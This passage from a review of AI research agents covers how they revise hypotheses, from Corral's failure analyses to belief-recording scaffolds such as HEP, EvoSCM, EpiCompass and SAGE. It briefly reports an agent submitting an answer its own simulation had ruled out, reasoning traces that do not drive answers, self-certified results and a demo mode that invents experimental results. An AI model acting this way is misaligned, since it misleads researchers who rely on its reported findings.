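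The labelling rules probably raise the figure further. Every tool response counts as evidence, even a message confirming that a file was saved. Evidence counts as used if it links to a hypothesis, a judgement or a commitment, but the rules do not allow a link from evidence straight to the next test. If an agent reads a file name and immediately opens the file, it has used the information, but the graph shows that information as ignored. Such steps are common in workflows, where the measured rate was highest.

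The 26% also needs careful reading because it is a share of all runs, including those where the first hypothesis was right and nothing contradicted it. According to the appendix, a contradiction stayed unresolved in 23% of Claude's runs, compared with the 41% in which Claude revised a hypothesis because of evidence. One run can contain both, so these figures don't give a rate of revision per contradiction, but they suggest that Claude often responded to contradictions.

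The 7% is harder to explain away, because a single well-tested hypothesis anywhere in a run would have been enough to count.

Three experts checked the labels on 25 runs and agreed with Claude 95.7% of the time, slightly more than they agreed with one another. They seem to have rated labels Claude had already produced, which works well for finding wrong links but poorly for finding missing ones, and several of the headline figures depend on missing links.

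### Two annotated failures

In one run, GPT-4o had to simulate silicon and needed a file describing the forces between the atoms. It listed the available files and saw `/potentials/SW`, which was a directory, but it wrote that SW was a file and put that path into its script. After three error messages and several rewrites, the simulation stopped because all eight atoms had disappeared. The agent suggested that it had heated the material too quickly or not let it settle, and changed those settings. The labelled graph of the run contains six hypotheses and no updates, and Ríos-García and colleagues present the run as a case of beliefs that never changed.

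The transcript allows a milder reading. By the time the atoms disappeared, the script pointed to `/potentials/SW/Si.sw`, a file inside the directory, so the agent had apparently corrected the path without writing that its earlier belief was wrong. The lost atoms were then a new problem, and it was reasonable to suspect the heating rate. The labels capture only the changes of belief that an agent states.

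In a second, more serious failure, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was trying to identify a molecule from its NMR spectrum, in which the size of each signal shows how many hydrogen atoms produce it. The agent proposed an isopropyl ester and simulated its spectrum, which had a signal from six hydrogens where the real spectrum had one from three. It wrote, "So this isn't isopropyl ester." Shortly afterwards it submitted the isopropyl ester as its final answer, on the grounds that simulations are approximate. That doesn't explain the mismatch, because an inexact simulation could put a signal in slightly the wrong place, but the number of hydrogens follows from the structure itself.

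*Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) also warns that a reasoning trace may look valid and still be "non-causal", meaning that the written steps did not produce the answer. An agent may also concede a point without giving up any part of its hypothesis. In *DISCERN* (2026), a test of agents on biological problems, 19 of 94 outcomes that produced a hypothesis included a concession, but the log does not establish that the agent abandoned the hypothesis.

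### Whether the model or the scaffold is responsible

Ríos-García and colleagues attribute the failures to the language models, and argue that better scaffolds alone cannot repair them. Part of their case is statistical. They gave each model sets of questions that tested its knowledge and reasoning in each domain, and estimated its abilities with item response theory, a method from exam design that works out the difficulty of the questions at the same time. They then used these abilities to predict success on the full tasks:

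```
log-odds of success = baseline
                    + knowledge ability + reasoning ability   (weighted)
                    + scaffold + detail of tool descriptions
                    + domain and difficulty level + individual task
```

Reasoning ability accounted for 41.4% of the variance that this equation explained, the combination of domain and difficulty for 30.1%, and the scaffold for 1.5%.

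That last figure is weak evidence about scaffolds in general. The two scaffolds tested differ mainly in how the model writes down a tool call, while the models range from very weak to fairly strong. The scaffold's effect also depended on the model, but none of the eight versions of the equation allows for this, so effects in opposite directions largely cancel when averaged. GPT-OSS-120B scored 0% on surface construction with ReAct and 100% with structured tool calling, while Claude scored 46% with ReAct and 22% with structured tool calling on the middle level of the ion task.

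Both scaffolds were also basic, with no planner or separate memory. When a run outgrew the context window, they cut earlier tool results to 100 characters, which could have deleted evidence. The project page, LamaLab's *Corral*, lists planning and reflection scaffolds that the study did not test. More elaborate designs may well help. *EvoSCM* (2026) gives an agent an explicit causal model that it must test and revise, and reports better explanations and predictions than baseline agents in physics, materials science and biology. However, *Toward Auditable AI Scientists* (2026), which proposes a protocol for recording hypotheses, found that planning alone did not produce explicit belief revision.

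The other evidence comes from an experiment in which Ríos-García and colleagues started agents partway through earlier runs, some successful and some failed. They copied in either the first one or two steps of a run or all but the last one or two, and repeated the tool calls so that the environment matched that point in the run.

When the agents had to build a property predictor, receiving one or two steps from a successful run raised their success rate. On the spectra, ion and synthesis planning tasks, success rose only when the agents received nearly the whole run, by which point most of the work was done. When they received a nearly complete failed run, success fell to 12% or less on the spectra and ion tasks but stayed at 40% or more on property prediction.

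The results from failed runs matter most for research loops, because each cycle starts from the record of the last one. An agent that receives a long argument for a wrong answer seems to continue it rather than question it. This explanation is an inference, because the experiment measured success, not revision. The failed runs may also have used up too much of the sample or the budget for the agent to recover.

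### Newer models

Corral tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, and GPT-4o, released in 2024, and nobody appears to have published a rerun on their successors. Science News notes that agents built on reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem step by step before answering, remain to be tested. GPT-OSS-120B does generate such reasoning, but 41% of its runs contained malformed responses, such as broken tool calls, so it was hardly a fair test of reasoning models. In *FALSIFYBENCH* (2026), 12 models had to discover hidden rules by proposing examples. Reasoning models generally tested and revised their hypotheses better than models trained only to follow instructions, but none of the 12 came close to the best possible performance.

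People are not perfect at this either, though Corral has no human results for comparison. *Failing to Falsify* (2026) recounts a 1960 experiment in which the psychologist Peter Wason asked 29 people to find the rule behind a sequence of three numbers. Six got it right on their first attempt, and 21 did eventually. Those who more often tested sequences that broke their own rule tended to do better.

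More recent studies use narrower tasks, but they suggest that the problem remains. *AbductionBench* (2026) gave eight models 15 to 25 clues about who was responsible for an event, spread over four to six turns. In 78.5% of the 400 episodes, the model named the same culprit at every turn. It went from a wrong first answer to a right final one in only seven episodes, and from right to wrong in two. This persistence is hard to defend because accuracy was low. GPT-5.6-Luna, for example, started at 24% and ended at 30%. But changing answers often does not solve the problem, since Qwen-3.5-2B, a small model, changed its answer in 48% of episodes and never reached the right one.

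*AhaPro* (2026) uses rebus puzzles, in which pictures and letters stand for words or phrases, to measure separately whether models notice a conflict and whether they act on it. Qwen 3.7 Plus detected a conflict in 77.8% of assessable traces but revised effectively in only 47.6% of those. Qwen 3.8 Max detected conflicts in just 38.0% and revised effectively in 67.3% of those. Multiplying the two rates shows that Qwen 3.7 Plus revised effectively more often overall, in about 37% of traces compared with about 26% for Qwen 3.8 Max. All the models in the study were more accurate at the end of their reasoning than at the start.

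An agent may also never find the evidence that would refute its hypothesis. In *Asking the right question is key to AI discovery* (2026), Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1-Sol had to find an equation by choosing where to take measurements. The true curve had a narrow peak in a region with no data. Both agents measured there less often than a random search would have. One used its measurements to distinguish between nearly identical equations for the rest of the curve, and missed the peak in every trial. Its hypotheses fitted everything it had measured, so it had no reason to revise them.

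### Two open-ended research projects

In Corral, a correct answer exists and the agent has at most 40 model calls to find it, whereas real research can take months and may have no clear answer. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents on the central questions of two papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, but not yet made public, so the agents could not look up the findings. The papers' original authors graded the results.

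One question was whether a language model's personality traits can be separated and controlled by changing its internal weights. The other was how to build a detector that warns when a model for tabular data is losing accuracy because new data differ from the old, using a property particular to that type of model. Each agent ran Claude Opus 4.8 in a scaffold called OpenClaw and had six days, $3,000 for model calls and extra money for computing.

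The original authors gave the personality paper 2 out of 6 and the detector paper 1, both clear rejections. They thought the agents' initial hypotheses were reasonable and similar to their own first ideas, but the agents ran into problems when those hypotheses failed.

The detector agent considered six approaches and rejected all of them within 14 hours, mostly after small tests on artificial data. It then wrote a paper arguing that a detector using the model's internals could not beat methods that ignore them, although it had 110 hours left before its original deadline to design a better test or look for a seventh approach. Viet Nguyen, one of the original authors, called this "a huge leap". The agent's own AI reviewer had made much the same objection, that "a null over six hand-designed statistics does not establish no advantage".

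The personality agent had planned to spend 36 to 48 hours exploring three methods. After five hours, it saw some positive results from the first and dropped the other two. Later tests overturned its main claims, and each time it replaced them with smaller ones. David Africa, one of the original authors, observed that its hypotheses "grew narrower and less interesting as it discarded each one".

These agents seem to have the opposite fault to those in Corral, since they gave up hypotheses too easily. But both faults come from misjudging how strong the evidence is. If a small experiment has a 30% chance of detecting a real effect and a 5% chance of a false alarm, a negative result has a probability of 70% if the effect is real and 95% if it is not. Someone who initially gives the effect a 50% chance of being real should lower that only to 42% (0.70 / (0.70 + 0.95)), which justifies running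 a larger experiment before abandoning the idea.

Once the agents had chosen a direction, criticism did not make them reconsider it. Their internal AI reviewer never recommended acceptance in about fifteen rounds of revision, and they responded by adding caveats, running extra checks and narrowing their claims. They could have started again by handing the question to a subagent that didn't know about the failed attempts, but they rarely did. They also left more than half of their model budget unspent.

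The agents did not rethink their projects, but they were more careful with individual results. When a replication seemed to reverse the detector agent's negative finding, the agent rechecked the statistics and found an error. Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that either agent had hidden or misrepresented results to make its paper more appealing.

A rerun of the detector project with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's Codex scaffold also ended in a negative finding. This agent did find a dataset with real rather than artificial changes, but it spent its $3,000 in just over two days, mostly on trying out hypotheses, and had little left to test its best candidate properly.

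Two research questions are a small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written the papers. Some of the lead researchers acknowledge that they are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without limit. The setup may have encouraged the negative conclusions, because it required a paper and gave the agents no way to report that they had not found an answer. A bug in OpenClaw forced the detector agent to restart 14 times and lose some of its working context, but the personality agent had only five such restarts and failed in much the same way. The researchers disagree about whether the cause was a lack of creativity, poor judgement or an inability to abandon an early conclusion.

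In a more controlled test, *ULTRADISCOVERY* (2026) puts agents in an artificial universe with a false official doctrine and finds that rejecting the doctrine does not lead them to the true account. In the main version of the test, agents had the evidence for an average of 5.0 "blocks" of the true account but established only 2.9.

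## Recording beliefs so that evidence can change them

Agents that have evidence but don't use it might do better if the scaffold made them write down what they believe and how strongly. Several systems from 2026 do this. The simplest attach a probability to each hypothesis and have the agent estimate a new one after each result. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability, gives how much the probability should change each time.

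### Bayes' rule in odds form

The odds of a hypothesis are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a belief of 0.8 means odds of 4 to 1. Write H for the hypothesis and e for a new piece of evidence. Then:

```
new odds          =  old odds        ×  likelihood ratio

P(H | e)             P(H)               P(e | H)
------------      =  ----------      ×  ------------
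P(not-H | e)         P(not-H)           P(e | not-H)
```

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if hypothesis H is true, divided by its probability if H is false. If the two probabilities are equal, the ratio is 1 and the belief should not change, however striking the result looks.

*Toward Auditable AI Scientists* illustrates its record-keeping scheme, the Hypothesis Evolution Protocol (HEP), with a belief that falls from 0.35 to 0.16 after one piece of evidence. The odds fall from 0.54 (0.35 / 0.65) to 0.19 (0.16 / 0.84). Dividing the new odds by the old gives a likelihood ratio of 0.35, so the agent treated the evidence as about 2.8 times as likely if the hypothesis was false as if it was true.

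HEP lets an agent declare a hypothesis refuted at 0.2 or below and supported at 0.8 or above. For a hypothesis that starts at 0.35, the odds must rise by a factor of about 7.4 to reach 0.8 but fall by a factor of only about 2.2 to reach 0.2. One moderately strong negative result is therefore enough for the agent to declare it refuted. A positive result of the same strength would raise it only to 0.60, and a second, independent one would raise it to 0.81.

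### The Hypothesis Evolution Protocol

HEP stores each hypothesis in a registry as a separate object, with a statement, a testable prediction, a belief and a list of any parent hypotheses. Every change goes into an append-only log, so the agent cannot edit or delete entries. Each entry has a cryptographic link to the one before it, which would expose tampering. The registry replays its log to find the current belief in a hypothesis.

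A hypothesis is always in one of five states: proposed, under test, supported, refuted or dormant. The agent marks a hypothesis dormant when it cannot test it any further, and must give a reason. It can generate a hypothesis from scratch, by taking inspiration from an existing one, by refining an existing one, or by merging several. It can refine or merge only hypotheses that already have a verdict or some evidence, so it cannot build one untested guess on another.

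A belief can change only when the agent attaches evidence, such as a simulation result or a published finding. For computations and analyses, the agent must also certify that the set-up was adequate and the result valid. Without this certificate, the result stays in the log but the belief does not change. The weakness of this rule is that the agent certifies its own work. The developers suggest adding an independent auditor.

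The agent also chooses the new number. After each piece of evidence, the language model writes down an updated belief and a rationale, but HEP does not instruct it to estimate a likelihood or multiply odds. The developers describe the beliefs as "elicited rather than computed". The factor of 2.8 above is only what the two numbers imply. HEP controls when a belief may change and which verdict that belief allows, but an agent could follow every rule and still raise its belief from 0.35 to 0.85 because of a result that fits the rival hypotheses equally well.

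The developers tested HEP with GPT-5.5 on three questions about crystals. Given a fixed machine-learned model of the forces between atoms, the agent had to find which crystal structure the model favoured for each compound in a family and explain the pattern. In one family, the agent's belief in a hypothesis rose from 0.45 to 0.83 after two tests, and the hypothesis became part of the final explanation. The agent's belief in a plausible textbook mechanism fell from 0.50 to 0.14, and its belief in a refined version of that mechanism fell from 0.58 to 0.18.

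On one of these questions, *Toward Auditable AI Scientists* compares HEP with an agent that plans, carries out the plan and then replans. Both agents used the same language model and computational tools, and each ran three times. The planning agent spent 83% of its steps on tests and none on belief updates, while the HEP agent usually updated its beliefs after receiving evidence.

This is weak evidence for HEP, because the protocol requires the behaviour that the developers counted. An HEP agent attaches evidence and changes a belief in a single tool call, which the developers counted as both evidence and a belief update. The planning agent had no such tool, so it could have changed its mind without stating a belief and still scored zero. A planning agent told to state its beliefs would have been a fairer control. The developers also did not compare the quality of the two agents' answers,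 so we don't know whether HEP leads to better conclusions.

The first warning sign in the recorded beliefs is that every hypothesis with a prior (the agent's belief in it when proposed) above 0.7 ended up as supported. The developers accept that the agent may have been right to be confident, or may not have tested these hypotheses severely enough. If the priors were well calibrated, about one in five hypotheses that started at 0.8 should have turned out false. The chance of seeing no failures would then be 11% among ten such hypotheses and about 1% among twenty. Each question produced only 10 to 20 hypotheses, and only some started this high, so luck remains possible.

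Second, merged hypotheses started at an average probability of 0.81, compared with 0.35 for those proposed from scratch. The average merged hypothesis therefore met the threshold for support before it was tested, and refuting it would take evidence about 17 times more likely if it were false than if it were true. Some confidence is reasonable, since there was already evidence for the parents. But a hypothesis that needs all its parents to be true cannot be more probable than the least probable parent. With four independent parents at 0.9 each, its probability would be only 0.66. A merger can also add exceptions that make a rule more likely to hold, so 0.81 may be right in some cases. HEP doesn't check whether the starting probability is justified, and its published rules don't stop an agent from attaching the parents' evidence to the merged hypothesis and counting it twice.

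### Stated and calculated beliefs

One possible remedy is to calculate each update instead of asking the language model for a number. The arithmetic is no longer the main obstacle. In *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*, Imran and colleagues (2025) found that larger, more capable models update more consistently with the theorem, even when trained only to predict text. In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) found that models generally break Bayes' rule when they answer directly, but come close to following it when they can reason step by step and run code.

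One test Filbry and colleagues used is ProteinWorld, where an agent identifies an invented protein from a series of measurements. The benchmark fixes the possible classes, the prior and the probability of each measurement for each class, so a correct answer exists. In real research, scientists rarely know these probabilities. For the brain-cooling study, nobody knows how likely the measurements from those 17 mice would have been if the cells had not been recycling nucleotides.

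Murphy (2026), in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, tested both kinds of belief on questions about future events. The agent searches for information and, after each step, writes down a probability, the main evidence for and against, and any open questions. Murphy ran the agent with and without this record on 400 questions, scoring it on a scale where perfect forecasts get 100 and a constant forecast of 50% gets 50. With the record, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 3.0 points higher and Gemini 3 Flash scored 2.0 points higher. GPT-5.4 scored 0.4 points lower, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

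The record may help by making the agent's forecasts more consistent. On questions from prediction markets, repeated forecasts by the two Gemini models differed by about two-thirds less when they kept a record, while those by GPT-5.4 differed slightly more. Murphy also tried having the model estimate likelihoods and then applying Bayes' rule explicitly, but this was less accurate than letting the model state its new probability directly. This is possibly because news reports often repeat one another, so multiplying their likelihood ratios as if the reports were independent exaggerates the evidence.

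Calculation is easier in a score-improving loop, where an agent can use past scores to predict the score of an untested candidate. In *BayesEvolve*, Wu, Yu and colleagues (2026) make such predictions, estimate their uncertainty, and use both to choose the next trial. On artificial optimisation problems, their agent made better use of a fixed number of trials than agents that relied on an archive of earlier results. The researchers have not yet tried it on programs or laboratory work.

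### EvoSCM: hypotheses that make predictions

*EvoSCM* expresses each hypothesis as a structural causal model, a diagram of which variables affect which others, with an equation for each effect. The equations give a numerical prediction for any experiment. EvoSCM keeps several of these models at once. In the physics tests, it starts with three to six and gives them equal weight, ignoring any confidence that the language model reports, so that a familiar textbook law is not favored at the start.

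In each cycle, the EvoSCM agent looks for an experiment for which the models predict different results, and records each prediction before running it. It then compares the predictions with the result and describes what each model got wrong. It uses this description to revise the model, preferably by changing a number or an equation, and changes the diagram only if the evidence requires it. The revised model must also fit the results of earlier experiments, or EvoSCM discards it.

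In a simulated gene network, this reversed an agent's belief. After four measurements, the agent preferred a model in which gene B activates gene C over one in which B represses C. It then chose experiments for which the two models made very different predictions. In one, the measured activity was 1.61, while the activation model had predicted 6.69 and the repression model 0.60. In another, the measurement was 115.25 and the predictions were 24.56 and 78.25. The repression model's predictions were also inaccurate, but they were closer both times, and after 16 measurements the agent switched to that model, which was the correct one.

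EvoSCM also did much better than an ordinary agent on DiscoverPhysics, a benchmark of simulated worlds with unfamiliar laws of motion. An agent solves a world if it accurately predicts how particles move and explains the law well.

| Language model | Explanation score, ordinary agent | Explanation score, EvoSCM | Solved per attempt, ordinary agent | Solved per attempt, EvoSCM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
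| GPT-5.4 | 39.8% | 65.3% | 1.9% | 38.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | 51.6% | 75.1% | 7.3% | 56.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 63.6% | 79.1% | 34.8% | 43.8% |

On the gene networks, GPT-5.6 Luna recovered the whole network correctly in 77% of cases with EvoSCM and 19% without it. Both versions had a description of the five possible types of network, so they had to choose among these types and test them rather than invent an explanation.

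In ablations with GPT-5.5 on DiscoverPhysics, replacing the causal models with prose hypotheses lowered the explanation score from 75% to 48%, slightly below the ordinary agent's score. Choosing experiments at random lowered it to 47%. The score fell to 63% when the agent kept only one causal model, and also when it did not commit to predictions in advance. The drop with prose hypotheses is a bad sign for HEP, which also uses them, but nobody has tested HEP on this benchmark.

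EvoSCM's physics version has other advantages. It runs pairs of experiments with identical random noise, so the noise cancels out, and it works through a fixed list of checks on the proposed law. The ablations don't isolate either feature, so the way it represents beliefs may not explain the whole gain.

### Judging every hypothesis against all the evidence

In HEP, a result changes belief only in the hypothesis to which the agent attaches it. Evidence for one hypothesis usually bears on others too, and ignoring this can mislead a search. *Evidence-Informed LLM Beliefs for Continual Scientific Discovery* (2026) examines AutoDiscovery, a system that looks for findings a language model would not have predicted. It measures surprise against the model's original beliefs, which stay fixed during the search. Across 7,500 hypotheses in five fields, findings that earlier results implied could therefore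 still appear new. This overstates progress and sends the search back to areas it has already covered.

Audited epistemic exploration is meant to keep all of an agent's beliefs up to date together. *Steering Automated Scientific Discovery via Audited Epistemic Exploration* (Yu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) implements it in a scaffold called EpiCompass. Each hypothesis is a piece of code that predicts the outcome of an experiment. After every new experiment or hypothesis, EpiCompass runs the hypotheses on all the experiments so far and marks each result as supporting, conflicting or neutral. The language model reads the resulting table and assigns a belief to every hypothesis. When the agent first submits an answer, it must review the whole record, and it can then revise the answer, experiment further or submit the answer unchanged.

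The beliefs must add up to 1, which HEP does not require. Filbry and colleagues explain such a rule with a bet. Suppose that exactly one of two outcomes will happen, and an agent gives them probabilities of 0.6 and 0.5. It should be willing to pay 0.60 and 0.50 for tickets that each pay 1 if their outcome occurs, so it would spend 1.10 and get back 1. Requiring the beliefs to add up to 1 prevents this loss, but it assumes that the correct hypothesis is on the list. If all the candidates are wrong, the least bad one can still receive a high belief. EpiCompass partly guards against this by listing experiments that none of the hypotheses explains.

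The language model still forms the beliefs, but it now bases them on calculated prediction errors. Yu and colleagues tested EpiCompass with three language models. On NewtonBench, where agents have to recover altered laws of physics, EpiCompass raised the share of correct laws by 6 to 15 percentage points compared with a plain ReAct agent. On a benchmark of enzyme reactions, the gains ranged from 2 to 16 points. Predictions on DiscoverPhysics also improved with all three models, but with Gemini 3.7 Flash the explanations scored slightly lower than the plain agent's (0.51 against 0.54).

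Yu and colleagues also counted the NewtonBench runs in which the agent recognised conflicting evidence but kept its belief. With Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, these fell from 15.7% to 9.5% of runs. Removing the belief update lowered accuracy on the enzyme tasks from 79.0% to 67.9%, a difference of nine tasks out of 81. The drop on NewtonBench was only 3 points, and the prediction error on DiscoverPhysics barely changed. Much of the remaining gain came from generating several candidate hypotheses at a time and from the final review. Yu and colleagues did not test HEP, so we can't tell which way of recording beliefs works better.

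### Rival explanations for a failed experiment

All these methods assume that a result is informative about the hypothesis. But if the code is broken, an experiment may fail whether or not the hypothesis is true. The likelihood ratio is then close to 1, and the agent should repair the code and leave its belief unchanged. Ma, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *One Reflection Is Not Enough*, built SAGE to help agents distinguish such failures from evidence against the hypothesis.

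If an experiment produces no measurements, SAGE sends it for code repair. Otherwise, the language model proposes three to five explanations for the disappointing result, which must include flaws in both the method and the experimental design, and must cite evidence for each. A separate call to the model, with instructions to be sceptical, scores how serious each problem is. A fixed rule then uses the most serious one to decide whether to accept the result, refine the method, redesign the experiment or abandon the hypothesis.

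In a study of forecasting methods, the first program had no entry point, so it ran no experiment. After SAGE repaired it, the program reported scaled errors of 23 and 49, which implied that the methods' errors were dozens of times larger than that of a simple baseline forecast. SAGE then found and corrected a mistake in the denominator of the scaled error, where the baseline's error goes. An agent that accepted the original values would have rejected the forecasting methods because of a faulty measure.

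Ma and colleagues compared SAGE with a simpler version of the same research pipeline that wrote a single reflection after each failure. SAGE obtained relevant measurements on 11 of 12 topics, and the simpler version on five. Two of the simpler version's failures were technical faults unrelated to the method. Excluding those topics, SAGE obtained relevant measurements on nine of ten and the simpler version on five. The difference is still large, but a relevant measurement shows only that an experiment ran, not that SAGE diagnosed the failure correctly. Some of the recoveries also began with simple code repairs.

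The ablations are more relevant to the use of rival explanations. An AI judge scored papers from the full system 5 to 8 out of 10, and papers from a version with only one explanation per failure 3 to 7. Papers from a version without the separate critic scored 5 to 7. These ranges overlap, and the full system's range conflicts with another table, in which one of its papers scored 4. When the same judge applied the standard of a major conference, it gave papers from both SAGE and the simpler version only 2 or 3 out of 10.

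SAGE also limits when an agent can give up on a hypothesis. If another model call gives at least 60% confidence that the experiment produced valid data, SAGE refines the hypothesis instead of abandoning it. This rule could have helped the detector agent that rejected six approaches in 14 hours, mostly after small tests. But it has an obvious drawback, because valid data are what should refute a false hypothesis. The rule treats a weak result and a clear refutation alike, whereas a likelihood ratio would distinguish them.

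### How much the scaffold can contribute

Ríos-García and colleagues found that the choice of scaffold explains very little of an agent's success. These results seem to conflict with that finding, but neither of the two scaffolds they tested kept a record of beliefs. On DiscoverPhysics, GPT-5.4 with EvoSCM had an explanation score of 65%, slightly above the 64% of the newer GPT-5.6 Sol without it. On some tasks, a scaffold that forces the agent to derive predictions from its hypotheses can evidently help as much as a better model.

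The language model still matters a great deal. EvoSCM raised the success rate per attempt by 49 percentage points with GPT-5.5 but by only 9 with GPT-5.6 Sol, so its advantage may shrink as models improve. The quality of the record also depends on which model writes it. *EvoSCM* reports that Qwen3.6, a small model, solved none of the physics worlds on its own. It succeeded in 15% of attempts when it used causal models it had developed itself, and in 40% when it used those developed by GPT-5.6 Sol.

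A weak model may also fail to use the scaffold properly. With HEP, GPT-5.5 generated an average of 14.7 hypotheses per run and reached a conclusion on all of them. GPT-4.1 generated four. In one of its three runs, it proposed three hypotheses and ran calculations but never attached the results as evidence, so its beliefs could not change.

The strongest results for EvoSCM and EpiCompass come from simulated worlds, where a program can turn a hypothesis into exact predictions and new experiments are easy to run. Many scientific hypotheses are less precise. For example, the hypothesis that cooled brains recycle nucleotides predicts which substances should rise or fall but not by how much, so several rival hypotheses may fit the same measurements. An agent could still record a probability for this hypothesis, but it would have to judge the likelihoods itself.

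## What is stored between cycles and how it is used

To continue an investigation in the next cycle, an agent needs both its list of beliefs and a record of which experiments it has run, their results and where the code is. It must still be able to find this information after compaction has shortened the working history. Kosmos passes such information on through its "world model", whose format its makers have not disclosed. The research states of several other systems from 2026 are described in enough detail to compare.

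### Tables, workspaces and logs

The simplest research state is a table of results, like the one Singh and colleagues' agents used. It is short and easy to read, but a low score could come from a bad idea or a bug in the code, and an agent reading the table in the next cycle can't tell which.

*EurekAgent* (Xin, Siow and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for problems with a measurable score. The system keeps a ranked list of the best solutions so far and a separate workspace for each hypothesis. In each round, one session of a coding agent reads the list and proposes new hypotheses, up to three in the published experiments. Each hypothesis then goes to a separate session with its own directory. A hidden scoring service grades every submission and updates the list, which the agents cannot edit. Sessions in the same round cannot see one another's workspaces, so they are less likely to converge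 on one approach. The next round can open any earlier workspace to read details missing from the list, including code, logs and change history.

This preserves nearly everything, but the agent in the next session has to work out the lessons itself. An agent may also depart from the hypothesis it was given, so a score in the list measures the program and not necessarily the hypothesis behind it. The list is therefore useful for finding a better program but is a poor record of which hypotheses were right.

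The system won medals on six of seven tasks from MLE-Bench Lite, a set of 22 past machine-learning competitions in which a good enough score earns a medal. The best rivals won five. Xin and colleagues ran each task once and did not test the system without the list or the workspaces, so it is unknown how much either contributed. The system also set a record for packing 26 circles into a square, with radii that add up to 2.635999, compared with 2.635986 before. The model calls cost less than $11. However, the scoring program allows overlaps of up to a millionth, and enlarging every radius by half a millionth would add 0.000013 to the total, as much as the system's improvement over the previous record.

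A chronological log records how the work proceeded as well as what it produced. *Autonomous Research Project Management as an Agent Skill* (Chen, Meng et al., 2026) borrows its log format from software teams, which divide a project into large "epics" and smaller "issues". Each epic or issue is a plain text file, and comments on an issue accumulate in order. Only a managing agent may write to these files. Worker agents receive self-contained instructions and return their results in a fixed format, so a worker that makes a mistake cannot alter the record directly, although the manager could still copy the mistake into it.

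Chen and colleagues tried this on one project, in which agents running DeepSeek V4 Flash developed a fast regression method for maps of sea temperature. AI reviewers rejected the hypothesis twice. The manager then sent the project back to the literature search, which added 15 citations, and a new version passed. A later hypothesis, that the method would forecast temperatures better than three simple alternatives, failed at all four time horizons under a rule set in advance, and the paper reported the failure. This shows that a log can help a project continue after setbacks, but it is a single case with no comparison. People also intervened four times, once to switch the whole study from artificial to real data.

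A log that keeps everything also keeps numbers that later work has replaced. The finished paper was therefore checked separately for outdated numbers, and a script reproduced all 77 of its quantitative claims from the current results.

### Summaries

A summary avoids this clutter but can lose important information. *AREX* (2026) describes an agent for questions whose answers must satisfy several conditions at once. Its developers trained the model to decide when to replace its working history with a summary. It usually does so at around 25,000 tokens, well before its 128,000-token context window is full. Two-thirds of the summaries come when the agent changes its search strategy.

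Nearly all the summaries (96%) contain a plan for the next step, and almost as many list the conditions still to check. Rejected answers appear in 82% and verified findings in 72%, but doubts about the validity of the evidence appear in only 14%. The agent may have had few doubts, but if it leaves one out of the summary, the finding it concerns will look settled from then on.

The developers tested the agent on BrowseComp, a benchmark of questions whose answers are hard to find on the web. Within a single round of research, it answered 71.4% correctly with summaries and 59.6% when it had to work from its full history. The gap may overstate the benefit of summaries, because the model had learned to work with them and then had to do without them. The test also doesn't show whether a summary is better than a log or a table.

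After each round, the agent rates its confidence in the answer. If its confidence is too low, it either continues from the useful findings or discards everything and restarts from the original question. Allowing further rounds raised accuracy from 71.4% to 82.5%. Restarting is one way to escape a long failed attempt, which agents in Corral rarely recovered from. But it also erases the list of rejected answers, so the agent may repeat the same failed approaches.

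### Graphs and trees

A graph of concepts stores entities and the relations between them, so an agent can find facts through the entities they concern. The sea-temperature project built one with 492 entities, but Chen and colleagues mention it only in passing. Better evidence comes from *H-Mem* (2026), a general agent memory that combines a graph of entities with a tree that groups memories by time and meaning. Removing the graph lowered accuracy from 92.0% to 87.9%, and removing the tree lowered it to 82.7%. Both evidently help an agent retrieve what it has stored, but neither represents a hypothesis or its evidence.

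*Harnessing Agents for Autonomous Research and Human-in-the-Loop Refinement* (Ye, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes PaperClaw, a system designed to take a project from a field of study to a finished paper. PaperClaw stores its hypotheses in a tree, along with each one's status and the experiment that tested it. The agent sets the criteria for support and refutation before the experiment. It can add more specific hypotheses below an existing one only if the experiment supports that one, and at most two at a time. HEP has a similar rule. But PaperClaw ends a branch when its hypothesis is refuted, even though a refutation can be a good source of ideas, as it was in Kosmos's study of ageing neurons.

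PaperClaw rewrites its records instead of adding to them, so the files always show the current state of the project. This avoids outdated numbers but makes it harder to see how a conclusion changed. PaperClaw also has a demonstration mode in which a language model makes up plausible results and no experiment is run, so a verdict in the tree may be based on invented results.

An AI judge scored PaperClaw's example papers 7.0 out of 10 on average and The AI Scientist's 4.8. The examples came from each project's own web page, and people had helped improve the PaperClaw papers. Ye and colleagues did not test PaperClaw without its tree.

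A tree does not connect a result in one branch to the hypotheses it may bear on in other branches. *Agentic Discovery with Active Hypothesis Exploration for Visual Recognition* (2026), in which agents design image-recognition models, therefore adds a "hypothesis memory bank" that combines the results for related hypotheses from all branches. The tree records which experiment led to which.

*Toward Generalist Autonomous Research via Hypothesis-Tree Refinement* (Jin, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes Arbor, a system from Renmin University of China and Microsoft Research built to improve a program through repeated experiments. Arbor's tree is the most thoroughly tested. The table below compares it with the other forms.

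| Form | Example | What it stores | Who may write | What the next cycle reads | What survives compaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Results table | Xin and colleagues | Ranked solutions and scores | The scoring service | The best solutions so far | The whole table |
| Chronological log | Chen and colleagues | Tasks, decisions and reviews | One managing agent | Instructions that the manager prepares from the log | The whole log, including outdated entries |
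| Summary | *AREX* | Findings, open conditions, rejected answers and a plan | The agent doing the research | The summary and anything since | Only what the agent included |
| Separate workspaces | Xin and colleagues | Code, logs and earlier versions | Each session, in its own workspace | Any workspace from an earlier round | All the files |
| Graph of concepts | *H-Mem* | Entities, relations and memories | The memory system | Memories linked to a query | The stored memories and links |
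| Tree of hypotheses | Jin and colleagues | Hypotheses, results, lessons and links to code | The coordinating agent | Untested hypotheses and earlier lessons | The whole tree |

Every form except the summary is stored outside the context window, so it survives compaction. The forms differ in how much the agent has to read before it can use an earlier result.

### How Arbor's tree works

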